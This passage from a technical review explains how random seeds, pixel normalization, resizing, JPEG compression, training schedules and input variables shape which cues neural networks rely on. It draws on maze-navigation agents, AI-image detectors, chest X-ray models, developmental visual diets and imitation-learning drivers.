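In a model with one weight for red and one for green, the random seed can determine which channel has more influence on the output. Yellow is encoded as (1, 1), the target output is 1, and the random starting weights are (0.3, −0.1). The first output is 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. Both inputs are 1, so every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Each weight gains 0.4, giving final weights of (0.7, 0.3). Training has removed the error but kept the initial difference of 0.4, so the model responds more strongly to red than to green. A seed that starts the weights at (−0.1, 0.3) leads to (0.3, 0.7) and a stronger response to green.

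This model always scores yellow above red or green alone, so it cannot explain why some agents choose a line over the gem. That takes a third input, equal to 1 for lines and 0 for gems. With starting weights of (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), each weight gains 0.2, and they end at (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The scores of the test objects are then:

- red line: 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9
- yellow gem: 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6
- green line: 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5

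This model chooses a red line over the gem but chooses the gem over a green line. Swapping the starting weights for red and green reverses both choices, even though the weight on shape stays at 0.4. Red adds the same amount to the red line and the yellow gem, so the choice between them depends on whether the weight on shape or the weight on green is larger. The numbers are only an illustration, because a convolutional network has no separate input for shape and does not simply add up its cues.

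### What the regression leaves unexplained

If the choice of channel drives the apparent preference for colour or shape, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than they had expected.

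Random error in the tests can explain little of the other 44%, because with 1,000 levels per agent, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. A straight line may be a poor fit, because preferences level off near 20% and 80%. The agents may also differ in how much they rely on shape. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In the three-weight model, this happens when shape has the largest weight and green the next largest, which is close to the researchers' guess about that agent.

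Even the 56% does not isolate the effect of channels, because both tests include a red line and an agent that avoided red lines for some other reason would score high on both. The agents that preferred red lines to green ones lost some competence while those that preferred green did not, which is some evidence of such a complication. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse may be responsible. Blanking one channel at a time in the trained agents would test the effect of channels more directly.

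Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel reveals the target. A yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in that channel, so the researchers expected the agents to choose the line, which has the right shape. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because the lines resembled walls. Yellow also contains green, so some agents may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason.

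### Rare outliers

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Some agents behaved in ways that were rare or unique:

- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.
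- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and navigated well in every test.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when a maze contained two white lines.

These results make it unlikely that each agent used only one channel. A yellow line on black is invisible in the blue channel, so an agent that used only blue would have gone to the white gem, and only Agent-439 clearly did. Agents that ignored blue also seem to have been rare, since the researchers listed two as outliers for failing to prefer a white line to a yellow one. Most agents probably combined blue with at least one other channel.

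The researchers say such outliers occur on the order of 1 in 500. They found them by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a particular oddity will recur. If Agent-439's preference occurs once in 512 runs, a batch of 100 agents would include an example only about 18% of the time, which affects how many seeds a test needs.

Seeds also affect how language models generalize. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. On pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

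The random seed has less influence when other design choices favour one rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could succeed in training by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets matched or that the brackets nested properly. On strings where the two rules gave different answers, most models clearly followed one or the other. Which rule a model followed depended mainly on its number of layers and the penalty on large weights. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, whatever their seed, while models with two or three layers could learn either.

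It is less clear whether rare outliers appear in larger models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was consistent except in two runs at the largest size, which were training failures with sudden spikes in loss. A search based on accuracy would miss a model like Agent-439, which is competent but has an unusual preference. Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers to many individual questions, and their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

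### Mazes where shape outweighs colour

Brown and Young used a wider range of goals and found that shape usually had more influence than colour. Each goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in red, blue or black. Some of their 298 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The test objects added green and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond.

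To predict an agent's preferences from its training, they describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 for everything else. The value of an object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where w is a set of ten numbers that changes during training. S, the saliency matrix, is the same for every agent. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the value of others. The predicted probability of choosing an object is proportional to eᵛ, and the probability of reaching neither object is proportional to 1.

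If w starts at zero and training runs to completion on a goal φ_g, the value of another object φ′ is proportional to

φ′ · SSᵀφ_g

The matrix SSᵀ acts as a table of similarities between features. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each feature drives generalization. They are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black.

Shape does not always outweigh colour. For an agent trained on a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross 7.9 and a red diamond 3.7, so shape clearly outweighs colour. For an agent trained on a red diamond, it gives a blue diamond 3.6 and a red cross 3.7, so the two are almost equal. The actual agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

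The off-diagonal entries describe what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature changes the value of another. Diamonds and filled circles have a similarity of 1.3, so training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, even though circles never appeared in training. Crosses and rings have a similarity of −1.5. Without these entries, the average prediction error rises from 0.151 to 0.177, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome the same probability.

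The confusion between colours fits their encoding. Black matches red, green and blue in two of the three channels, while any two of red, green and blue match in only one. The similarities in the fitted matrix follow this pattern. They are positive between black and each other colour, and negative between every other pair. This is only suggestive, because Brown and Young did not train agents with a different colour encoding.

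### Why the results differ

Image size could explain why agents favoured colour in the original maze. Lines there were often only a few pixels in size, whereas Brown and Young's 128×128 images gave each square of their 8×8 mazes 16×16 pixels. Image size is less likely to explain why Brown and Young's results differ from those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose 5×5 mazes gave each square about 13×13 pixels.

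The walls in Brown and Young's mazes were black, so black could not identify a goal by itself, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape. Across the features used as goals, the diagonal entries average 6.2 for shapes and 3.6 for colours. Leaving out black raises the colour average only to 4.7, so black explains only part of the difference.

The tests also differ in how much colour the test object shares with the training object. A red line keeps the shape of the yellow training line and one of its two colour channels, while a blue cross keeps the shape of a red cross but none of its colour. This should have favoured shape in the yellow-line maze, which makes the disagreement harder to explain. The floor colour complicates the comparison. Brown and Young's floor cannot have been black, because their agents learned to find black goals. On a white floor, a red cross would be invisible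 in the red channel and dark in the other two, and a blue cross would be dark in red and green, so the two would look identical in the green channel.

Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to a general tendency of convolutional networks, citing two earlier studies. In one of these, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Given an object and two possible matches, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, the classifiers chose the shape match 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. All 15 favoured shape, though the strength of the preference varied with the seed. The classifiers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in which shape is often a good guide to the label, so colour and shape were not equally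 good guides, unlike in the yellow-line maze.

*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) gives more direct evidence that the training labels matter. Networks developed a preference for shape when the labels depended on shape, and for colour when the labels depended on colour. The colour preference took less data to develop. Encoding textures in the red, green and blue channels made even untrained networks favour shape. Putting texture in a fourth channel avoided this, and untrained networks then chose the colour match 42% of the time and the shape match 38%.

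The two maze studies also used different networks and training lengths, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 or more agents on the same goal with different seeds, which shows how much the outcome varies. Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of goals, which is better for finding an average across many goals. They argue that the symmetries among their many training sequences partly make up for the lack of repeated seeds.

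That argument is weaker for the 108 agents that trained without a second object in the maze. Twelve of them trained on a single goal, and the other 96 started as copies of those twelve and then trained on another goal. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training tend to persist, so an unusual preference in one of the original twelve could carry over to all eight of its copies.

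## Normalization, resolution and compression of images

In the original yellow-line maze, software shrank the game's images before the agents received them. Photographs usually go through more steps. A camera or website compresses the picture, and the software that feeds the network decodes the file, resizes and crops the image, and rescales the pixel values. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 pretrained image networks, gives the typical order as resizing, cropping and normalization.

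Rescaling pixel values by fixed constants changes only how the image is encoded. Resizing and compression discard detail and leave marks that can reveal how someone processed the image.

### Scaling and normalizing pixel values

Many pipelines divide every pixel value by 255, so black is 0 and white is 1. All cues shrink by the same factor, so in the two-cue example each would keep its share of the output. Only the speed of learning changes, and a higher learning rate makes up for that.

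Per-channel normalization can change the balance between cues. It uses the formula

x′ = (x − m_c) / s_c

where x is a pixel's value in channel c, and m_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the whole training set. The same constants apply to every image, so anyone who knows them can recover the original values.

Suppose the red and blue channels both have a mean of 0.5, but red has a standard deviation of 0.25 and blue only 0.05, because most of the images contain about the same amount of blue. Two pixels each identify the class. One has a red value of 0.7 in the first class and 0.3 in the second, and the other has a blue value of 0.6 in the first class and 0.4 in the second. Measured from the mean, the red cue has size 0.2 and the blue cue has size 0.1. Normalization divides each by its channel's standard deviation, which changes the sizes to 0.8 and 2. In the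 two-cue model, red's share of the output falls from 0.80 to 0.14.

The effect is tiny with ordinary photographs. The usual standard deviations for ImageNet are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so two equally large cues in the red and green channels get shares of 0.49 and 0.51. The effect should be larger for video games with a limited palette, or for satellite images whose channels record different kinds of light. The divisor doesn't have to be the standard deviation. A designer who wanted agents to rely less on red could divide the red channel by a larger number, which would weaken the cue without removing it. Testing this in the small version of the yellow-line maze would take little compute.

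Subtracting the mean also changes how much dark regions affect training. Each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a black pixel, which is 0 in every channel, leaves those weights unchanged. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −2 and white becomes +2, so dark regions affect the weights as much as bright ones.

Some pipelines normalize each image by its own mean and standard deviation, which discards its overall brightness and contrast. A three-pixel image with values of 10, 20 and 30 becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do images with values of 110, 120 and 130 or 20, 40 and 60. This can stop a model from using brightness as a shortcut, for instance when one hospital's scanner produces darker images than another's, but it also removes information that would help a model tell day from night.

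If the pipeline also treats each channel separately, it can erase differences in colour. On a black background, a yellow object has full values in the red and green channels, while an orange one has full red and about half green. If the two objects have the same shape and size, normalization turns the two values in each image's green channel into the same pair of numbers, so the network receives identical inputs.

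Per-image normalization can also make a cue easier to extract. If a white object covers a fraction f of a black image, the mean is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so normalization changes the white pixels to √((1 − f)/f) and the black ones to −√(f/(1 − f)). These values are 3 and −0.33 if the object covers a tenth of the image, and 1 and −1 if it covers half. A network can then find the object's size from any single pixel, whereas without normalization it would have to add up many pixels.

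### Resizing and compression

Shrinking an image removes the finest detail first. If each new pixel is the average of an 8×8 block of old ones, a bright line one pixel wide keeps an eighth of its contrast, while a bar as wide as the block keeps all of it. A checkerboard of single pixels turns uniform grey. Shrinking therefore favors broad cues over thin lines and fine textures, and can erase very small cues.

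JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the finest patterns most coarsely. A quality setting of up to 100 controls the amount of rounding. At high settings people rarely notice any change, but the rounding removes some faint texture and leaves a regular pattern in the data that the original scene did not contain.

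The marks that processing leaves on an image carry information about the label only when the processing differs between classes. A model can then use them as a cue, often a very predictive one.

### Detectors that learned the file format

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found a compression cue in datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images. In all six datasets they examined, most or all of the real photographs were JPEG-compressed, while the generated images were stored as PNGs, a lossless format. They ran their experiments on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with a similar number of images from eight generators. Researchers normally train a detector on images from one generator and test it on images from the others. ResNet-50 detectors were almost perfect on images from their training generator and poor on those from most of the others.

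Grommelt and colleagues then compressed the generated test images at a quality setting of 95. The detectors averaged 53.9% accuracy across all generators, when guessing would give about 50%. Nearly all the additional errors came from classifying generated images as real.

Compression could have caused this by destroying the traces that generators leave, so the researchers also tested real photographs that had never been compressed. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator traces to destroy, so the detector must have been treating compression as evidence that an image was real.

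Image size provided another cue, even though the detectors resized every image to 224×224 pixels. Most ImageNet photographs were around 450×450 pixels, so resizing roughly halved their width and height. Images from the generator GLIDE started at 256×256 and shrank by an eighth, while those from BigGAN started at 128×128 and were enlarged. The amount of resizing affects an image's fine detail. To test whether the detectors used this cue, the researchers retrained them without the compression cue and sorted the real photographs by size. The BigGAN detector did well on most photographs but poorly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, close to the size of BigGAN's images. The Midjourney detector, trained on generated images of 1024×1024 pixels, did worse on larger photographs.

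Processing the real and generated images the same way improved the detectors. When all training images had a JPEG quality of 96, average accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. For three generators that produce 512×512 images, the researchers also matched sizes by using only photographs with sides between 450 and 550 pixels. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. Some of this gain may have come from balancing the content of the two classes, which the researchers also did at this stage.

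One set of scores got worse, with detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images losing about 7 percentage points on images from Wukong, another generator with 512×512 output. The original scores were probably too high because the two generators shared the size cue.

To the researchers' surprise, removing the compression cue slightly improved detectors' performance on new generators. The cue was present for all eight generators, so it should have helped detectors trained on one work on others. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that without the easy cue, the detectors had to learn traces that survive resizing. They also point out that generators trained on JPEG photographs imitate compression marks. A detector may therefore have learned to tell real marks from imitations, and the imitations may differ between generators.

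Randomly compressing training images, a common precaution, removes only part of the cue, because the real photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images once. The second compression leaves its own marks.

Later work on detectors accounts for this problem. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a version of GenImage whose generated images are compressed to match the real ones, and on a dataset in which neither kind is compressed. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate scores for compressed and uncompressed photographs.

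### Traces in general-purpose encoders

Compression predicted the label in GenImage, so training encouraged detectors to learn about it. Ramos and colleagues looked for similar traces in networks trained for general purposes. They processed images in different ways, ran them through each frozen network, and trained a linear classifier on the network's output to identify the processing. Vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, learn by matching images to text. With the best of these encoders, the classifier identified which of six JPEG settings had been used more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

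Cameras also leave traces in images. The researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and covered the central 95% of each one to limit clues from its content. The classifier then used the remaining border to predict which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. It was right more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

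Whether the traces are harmful depends on how they are distributed. Ramos and colleagues classified images by finding the most similar ones in a labelled collection. When they assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same processing. For some encoders, it fell much further when images of the other classes shared the test image's processing and images of the correct class did not. This is a cue-conflict test, because the content points to one class and the processing to another. JPEG compression had the largest effect.

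A similar test used 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one scene taken with a modern smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other in a collection. Some encoders were almost perfect when the query and the wrong answers came from different types of camera, but one of these encoders succeeded less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

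Networks trained by self-supervision, which learn from images without labels, were the least affected. Their training normally includes large random changes to the images, which Ramos and colleagues suspected was the reason. They trained a vision-language encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The changes greatly reduced the traces of processing and their effect on recognition, but they reduced the traces of cameras less consistently. Random changes can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, carries weaker traces of JPEG compression even though it trained without such changes.

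### X-rays and scans

Medical images vary in exposure, viewing angle and display settings, and these can differ between groups of patients. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could recognize patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which clinical experts often cannot do. Body mass did not explain this result. A model given only patients' body-mass index scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body mass. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the cue lay in the grey values instead of the anatomy, and found that a model could identify race from a count of how many pixels had each grey value, which discards all spatial structure.

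Per-image normalization would not remove such a cue entirely, since it shifts and stretches the distribution of grey values but keeps its shape. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested a stronger method that evens out contrast separately in small tiles across the image. They also tried masking, which blanks out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, and cropping, which cuts the picture to a rectangle around them. They trained a network to diagnose diseases from 34,400 chest X-rays, then froze it and trained a classifier to predict race from its output. Each score is an average over five seeds, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1:

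| Processing | Race, original dataset | Race, outside dataset | Diagnosis, original dataset | Diagnosis, outside dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Evening out the contrast made no difference to race recognition, although it must have changed the distribution of grey values considerably. The networks could probably recover the same information in other ways.

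Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the encoding of race with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because cropping lowered the race classifier's score only on the outside dataset. The classifier may have transferred less well to another hospital's images, even if the network's output contained as much information about race as before.

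A model can recognize race without using it for diagnosis. On the outside dataset, the average difference in diagnostic score between racial groups was 0.078 without processing and 0.079 with masking, the method that reduced race recognition most. The difference was 0.071 with local contrast adjustment, which didn't reduce race recognition. Cropping lowered the difference to 0.068 but raised it slightly on the original dataset.

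The effects may also be small because Sutariya and Petersen had already made the images more alike. They excluded side views, following a 2024 study in which, by their account, Lotter found that technical settings such as the view contribute heavily to race recognition. According to the title of Lotter's paper, mitigating these factors also reduces underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen accept that their methods might have had larger effects in a less careful set-up. Their frontal images still differed in view, because the X-ray beam passed from front to back in some and from back to front in others.

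Display settings can separate sick patients from healthy ones even more directly. A CT scanner records a wide range of densities, and radiology software maps part of that range, called a window, to the greys on a screen. *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* describes chest scans exported by one institution. The scans of patients with a clot in a lung artery mostly used a window 400 units wide centred on 25, and were saved as lossy JPEG files. The normal scans used a window 525 to 530 units wide centred on 70.

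With these settings, soft tissue with a density of 50 gets a grey value of 143 in the patients with clots and about 118 in the others. A classifier trained on the exported images could separate the groups by the brightness of ordinary tissue, without detecting any clots. Applying the same window to all the original scanner data would remove this cue. The exported images are harder to correct because the narrower window turns every density above 225 pure white.

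### Texture and shape

Resizing, blur and contrast also affect the balance between cues in the object itself, unlike the processing cues in these datasets, which came from outside the scene. Texture and shape are the most studied pair. When the two conflict, a network has a texture bias if it usually classifies the image by texture, as ResNet-50 did with the cat in elephant skin, and a shape bias if it usually classifies by outline.

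Texture has two advantages over outlines in a standard encoding. A small filter can detect a patch of fur without using the rest of the picture, whereas detecting an outline requires relating distant pixels to each other. The same texture also repeats across an object's surface, which amplifies it by the √k rule.

Blurring an image weakens fine texture and keeps large outlines, so it should make a network rely more on shape. But blurring every training image would make the network worse at recognizing sharp ones. Several research groups have therefore degraded images only early in training, much as infants' vision starts out blurred and nearly colourless.

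### Grey and blurred images early in training

In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) tested children in India who were born with cataracts and gained their sight through surgery. These children did much worse when pictures changed from colour to greyscale, while children born with normal sight were unaffected, according to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*. The researchers proposed that normally sighted babies learn to recognize objects by brightness before their colour vision matures. The treated children had good colour vision as soon as they could see, so they may have come to depend on colour.

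Researchers trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, in three ways. A network trained on greyscale images first and colour images later could recognize objects in both. One trained only on colour images did badly on greyscale images and on images with altered hues. A network trained on colour first and greyscale later was less accurate on greyscale images than the one that started with greyscale, so the order of training also mattered.

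Wallis and Martin (2025) dispute the evidence from the children in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*. They point out that some children in the comparison group scored close to 100% and had little room to improve with colour. On the log-odds scale, which allows for such limits, a rise from 90% to 95% is a change of 0.75, while a rise from 50% to 55% is a change of 0.20. When they reanalysed the data on this scale, the results were between 3 and 33 times as likely if the two groups relied on colour equally as if they did not. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends on which statistical model is more appropriate. Their criticism does not apply to the AlexNet experiments, which show how the order of training affects a network whether or not children learn the same way.

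Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, extended the approach to sharpness and contrast. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 and used them to set the image quality at each stage of training. In their main schedule, each pass through the data corresponds to two months of life. The formula for colour at age t is

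I_t = (1 − S_t) · I_gray + S_t · I_RGB

where S_t rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. The greyscale image has the same value in all three channels, so the difference between any two channels is S_t times what it was in the original. S_t therefore acts as an amplification factor for colour. At S_t = 0.25, a pure red pixel still stands out in the red channel, but by 64 instead of 255. Apart from rounding, the formula removes colour information only when S_t is exactly 0. At every other value it is a re-encoding that makes colour less available.

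For sharpness, they blurred the images by an amount that decreases with age. For contrast, they split each image into wave patterns of different widths and deleted every pattern whose strength fell below

T_t = P_max · β · (1 − C_t) / max(|t/λ|, 1)

Here P_max is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, C_t is the contrast sensitivity (from 0 to 1) at age t, and β and λ are settings the researchers tuned. If C_t is 0 at birth and β is 0.0001, every pattern weaker than a ten-thousandth of P_max disappears. As C_t approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero.

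The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 categories, and tested it on sharp images with conflicting shapes and textures. With ordinary training, the model chose the shape in 34% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and its accuracy on normal images was 63.0%. One version of the schedule raised the shape share to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised the shape share to 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the strongest raised the share to 90%. The shape share for adults is about 96%. The main schedule also increased shape bias in eight other architectures.

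Reducing contrast increased the shape share far more than blurring did. On a smaller dataset, Lu and colleagues trained networks with only some parts of the schedule. Blur alone raised the shape share from 34% to 41%, blur with reduced colour to 44%, reduced contrast alone to 73%, and all three together to 85%. They argue that the strong patterns in an image mostly carry the overall structure of objects, while weak ones carry texture, even when they are broad enough to survive blurring. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between 41% and 73% is probably too large to be due to the random seed.

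The order of the stages mattered, as it had with AlexNet. When the researchers shuffled them at random, the network received the same mixture of degraded images but made fewer choices based on shape.

A high score on conflicting images can overstate how well a network recognizes shapes, so Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden figure. A ResNet-50 trained normally identified 8.7% of the figures. One trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, which also scores high for shape bias, identified 14.3%. A network trained with the strongest version of the schedule identified 36.2%.

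*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), a later study, used video instead of still images. It reports that networks trained without labels became more robust to corrupted images when their training videos gained colour and sharpness in stages, and also when the early videos changed smoothly over time.

### Degraded images with a predictive cue

Degrading the input helps only if it weakens the unwanted cue more than the intended one. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, separate the quality of an image from the reliability of the cues in it. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and laid one of ten textures over each. They varied the probability p that the texture matched the class of the object. With K classes, the texture provides

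I = log₂K + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

bits of information about the class. With ten classes, this is 0 when p is 0.10 and 3.32 when p is 1.

In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on raw pixels and on the outputs of six pretrained networks. The results are averages over all seven:

| Texture matches object | Bits | Correct, ordinary test | Correct, conflict test | Chose texture in conflict |
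|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded images | 3.32 | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

The steepest change comes between 75% and 100%. At 75%, a quarter of the training examples penalise a classifier that follows the texture. At 100%, none do, so which feature the classifier uses depends on availability.

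Classifiers trained on clear images with a perfectly reliable texture recognized 35.6% of the objects when the texture was removed from the test images. Degrading the training images lowered this to 12.9%. The degradation seems to have hidden the objects more than the texture.

The form of the cue still mattered when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with fainter and stronger textures. When the texture always matched, accuracy in the conflict test was 28.2% with the faintest overlay and 7.8% with the strongest, partly because a strong overlay also obscures the object. But when the texture carried no information, accuracy fell proportionally less, from 70.4% to 52.0%, so the model also relied less on the fainter texture as a shortcut.

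These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, whose contrast threshold removes much of the texture. Park and colleagues found something similar in an artificial task with four shapes and four textures. A small transformer that trained normally got 3.8% right when the cues conflicted, while one that trained first on silhouettes, masks and edges, which contain little or no texture, got 64.3% right. A small convolutional network improved from 5.6% to 81.2% when its early training images had random textures, so making a visible cue unreliable can also reduce a model's reliance on it.

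The improvement disappeared with further training on biased data. Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from scratch on the CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained with uninformative textures got 30.5% right in the conflict test, compared with 8.8% when the texture matched 75% of the time. The researchers then continued training on images where the texture was a highly reliable guide. The accuracy of the networks that had started with uninformative textures fell to 4.7% after one pass through those images and to zero after 48.

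The shape bias in Lu and colleagues' networks lasted until the end of training, when the images were nearly normal, perhaps because the images changed gradually. The schedule followed human contrast sensitivity, which matures slowly, so the networks spent much of their training without the weaker patterns. Texture is also a less reliable guide in ordinary photographs than in Park and colleagues' overlaid images, so the later images would have been less likely to shift the networks away from shape. A direct comparison would involve fine-tuning a network on the overlaid images after it had completed the developmental schedule. If one pass were enough to make it follow texture, anyone adapting such a network would have to control the unwanted cue in the new data as well.

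## Which variables an agent observes, and in which coordinates

Besides images, many agents receive measurements such as a car's speed, a robot's joint angles or the coordinates of objects in a game. In several experiments, adding an extra variable made agents perform much worse, even though a network can learn to ignore measurements it doesn't need. Measuring positions from the wrong origin also made agents perform much worse.

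### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two imaginary cars, each driven by a network trained through behavioural cloning to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. One network receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking from the light without detecting pedestrians. It therefore drives badly on the road even though its predictions on the recordings are accurate.

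Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, the driver brakes 20 times for 50 frames each, and an indicator light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.6% of the time. But a network that drives by this rule starts with the light off and never brakes, because only braking turns the light on.

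This shortcut fails when the network drives, even if the test conditions don't change. In the recordings, the light comes on when the expert brakes, so it reflects the expert's reasons for braking, such as pedestrians. On the road, the network's own output controls the light, so the light no longer carries information about pedestrians. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a learner treats something that accompanies the expert's actions, here an effect of them, as their cause.

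The cars are hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. In the games, they printed a symbol for the action on the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when they played, so a designer who chose the encoding with the lower validation loss would have ended up with the worse player.

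The same pattern appears in Wang and colleagues' simulated driving results, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out by experiment which variables to remove. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible selections, or 1,024 for ten variables. They train a single network to handle all of them:

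π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so a zero in G blanks out the matching input. They then look for the best G, either by letting the network act and measuring its reward or by asking the expert about situations where different choices of G lead to different actions. Both methods collect new evidence, because a misleading variable can fit the recordings as well as the right one.

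### A car that stays stopped

Giving a driving network the car's own speed as an input can mislead it. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks on simulated city driving, using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed as inputs. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so a speed of zero predicts no acceleration. Some of the trained networks stopped and then failed to start again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

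The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed still. In most conditions, the networks trained on only 10 hours drove best. Additional hours of ordinary driving mostly repeat the same correlation.

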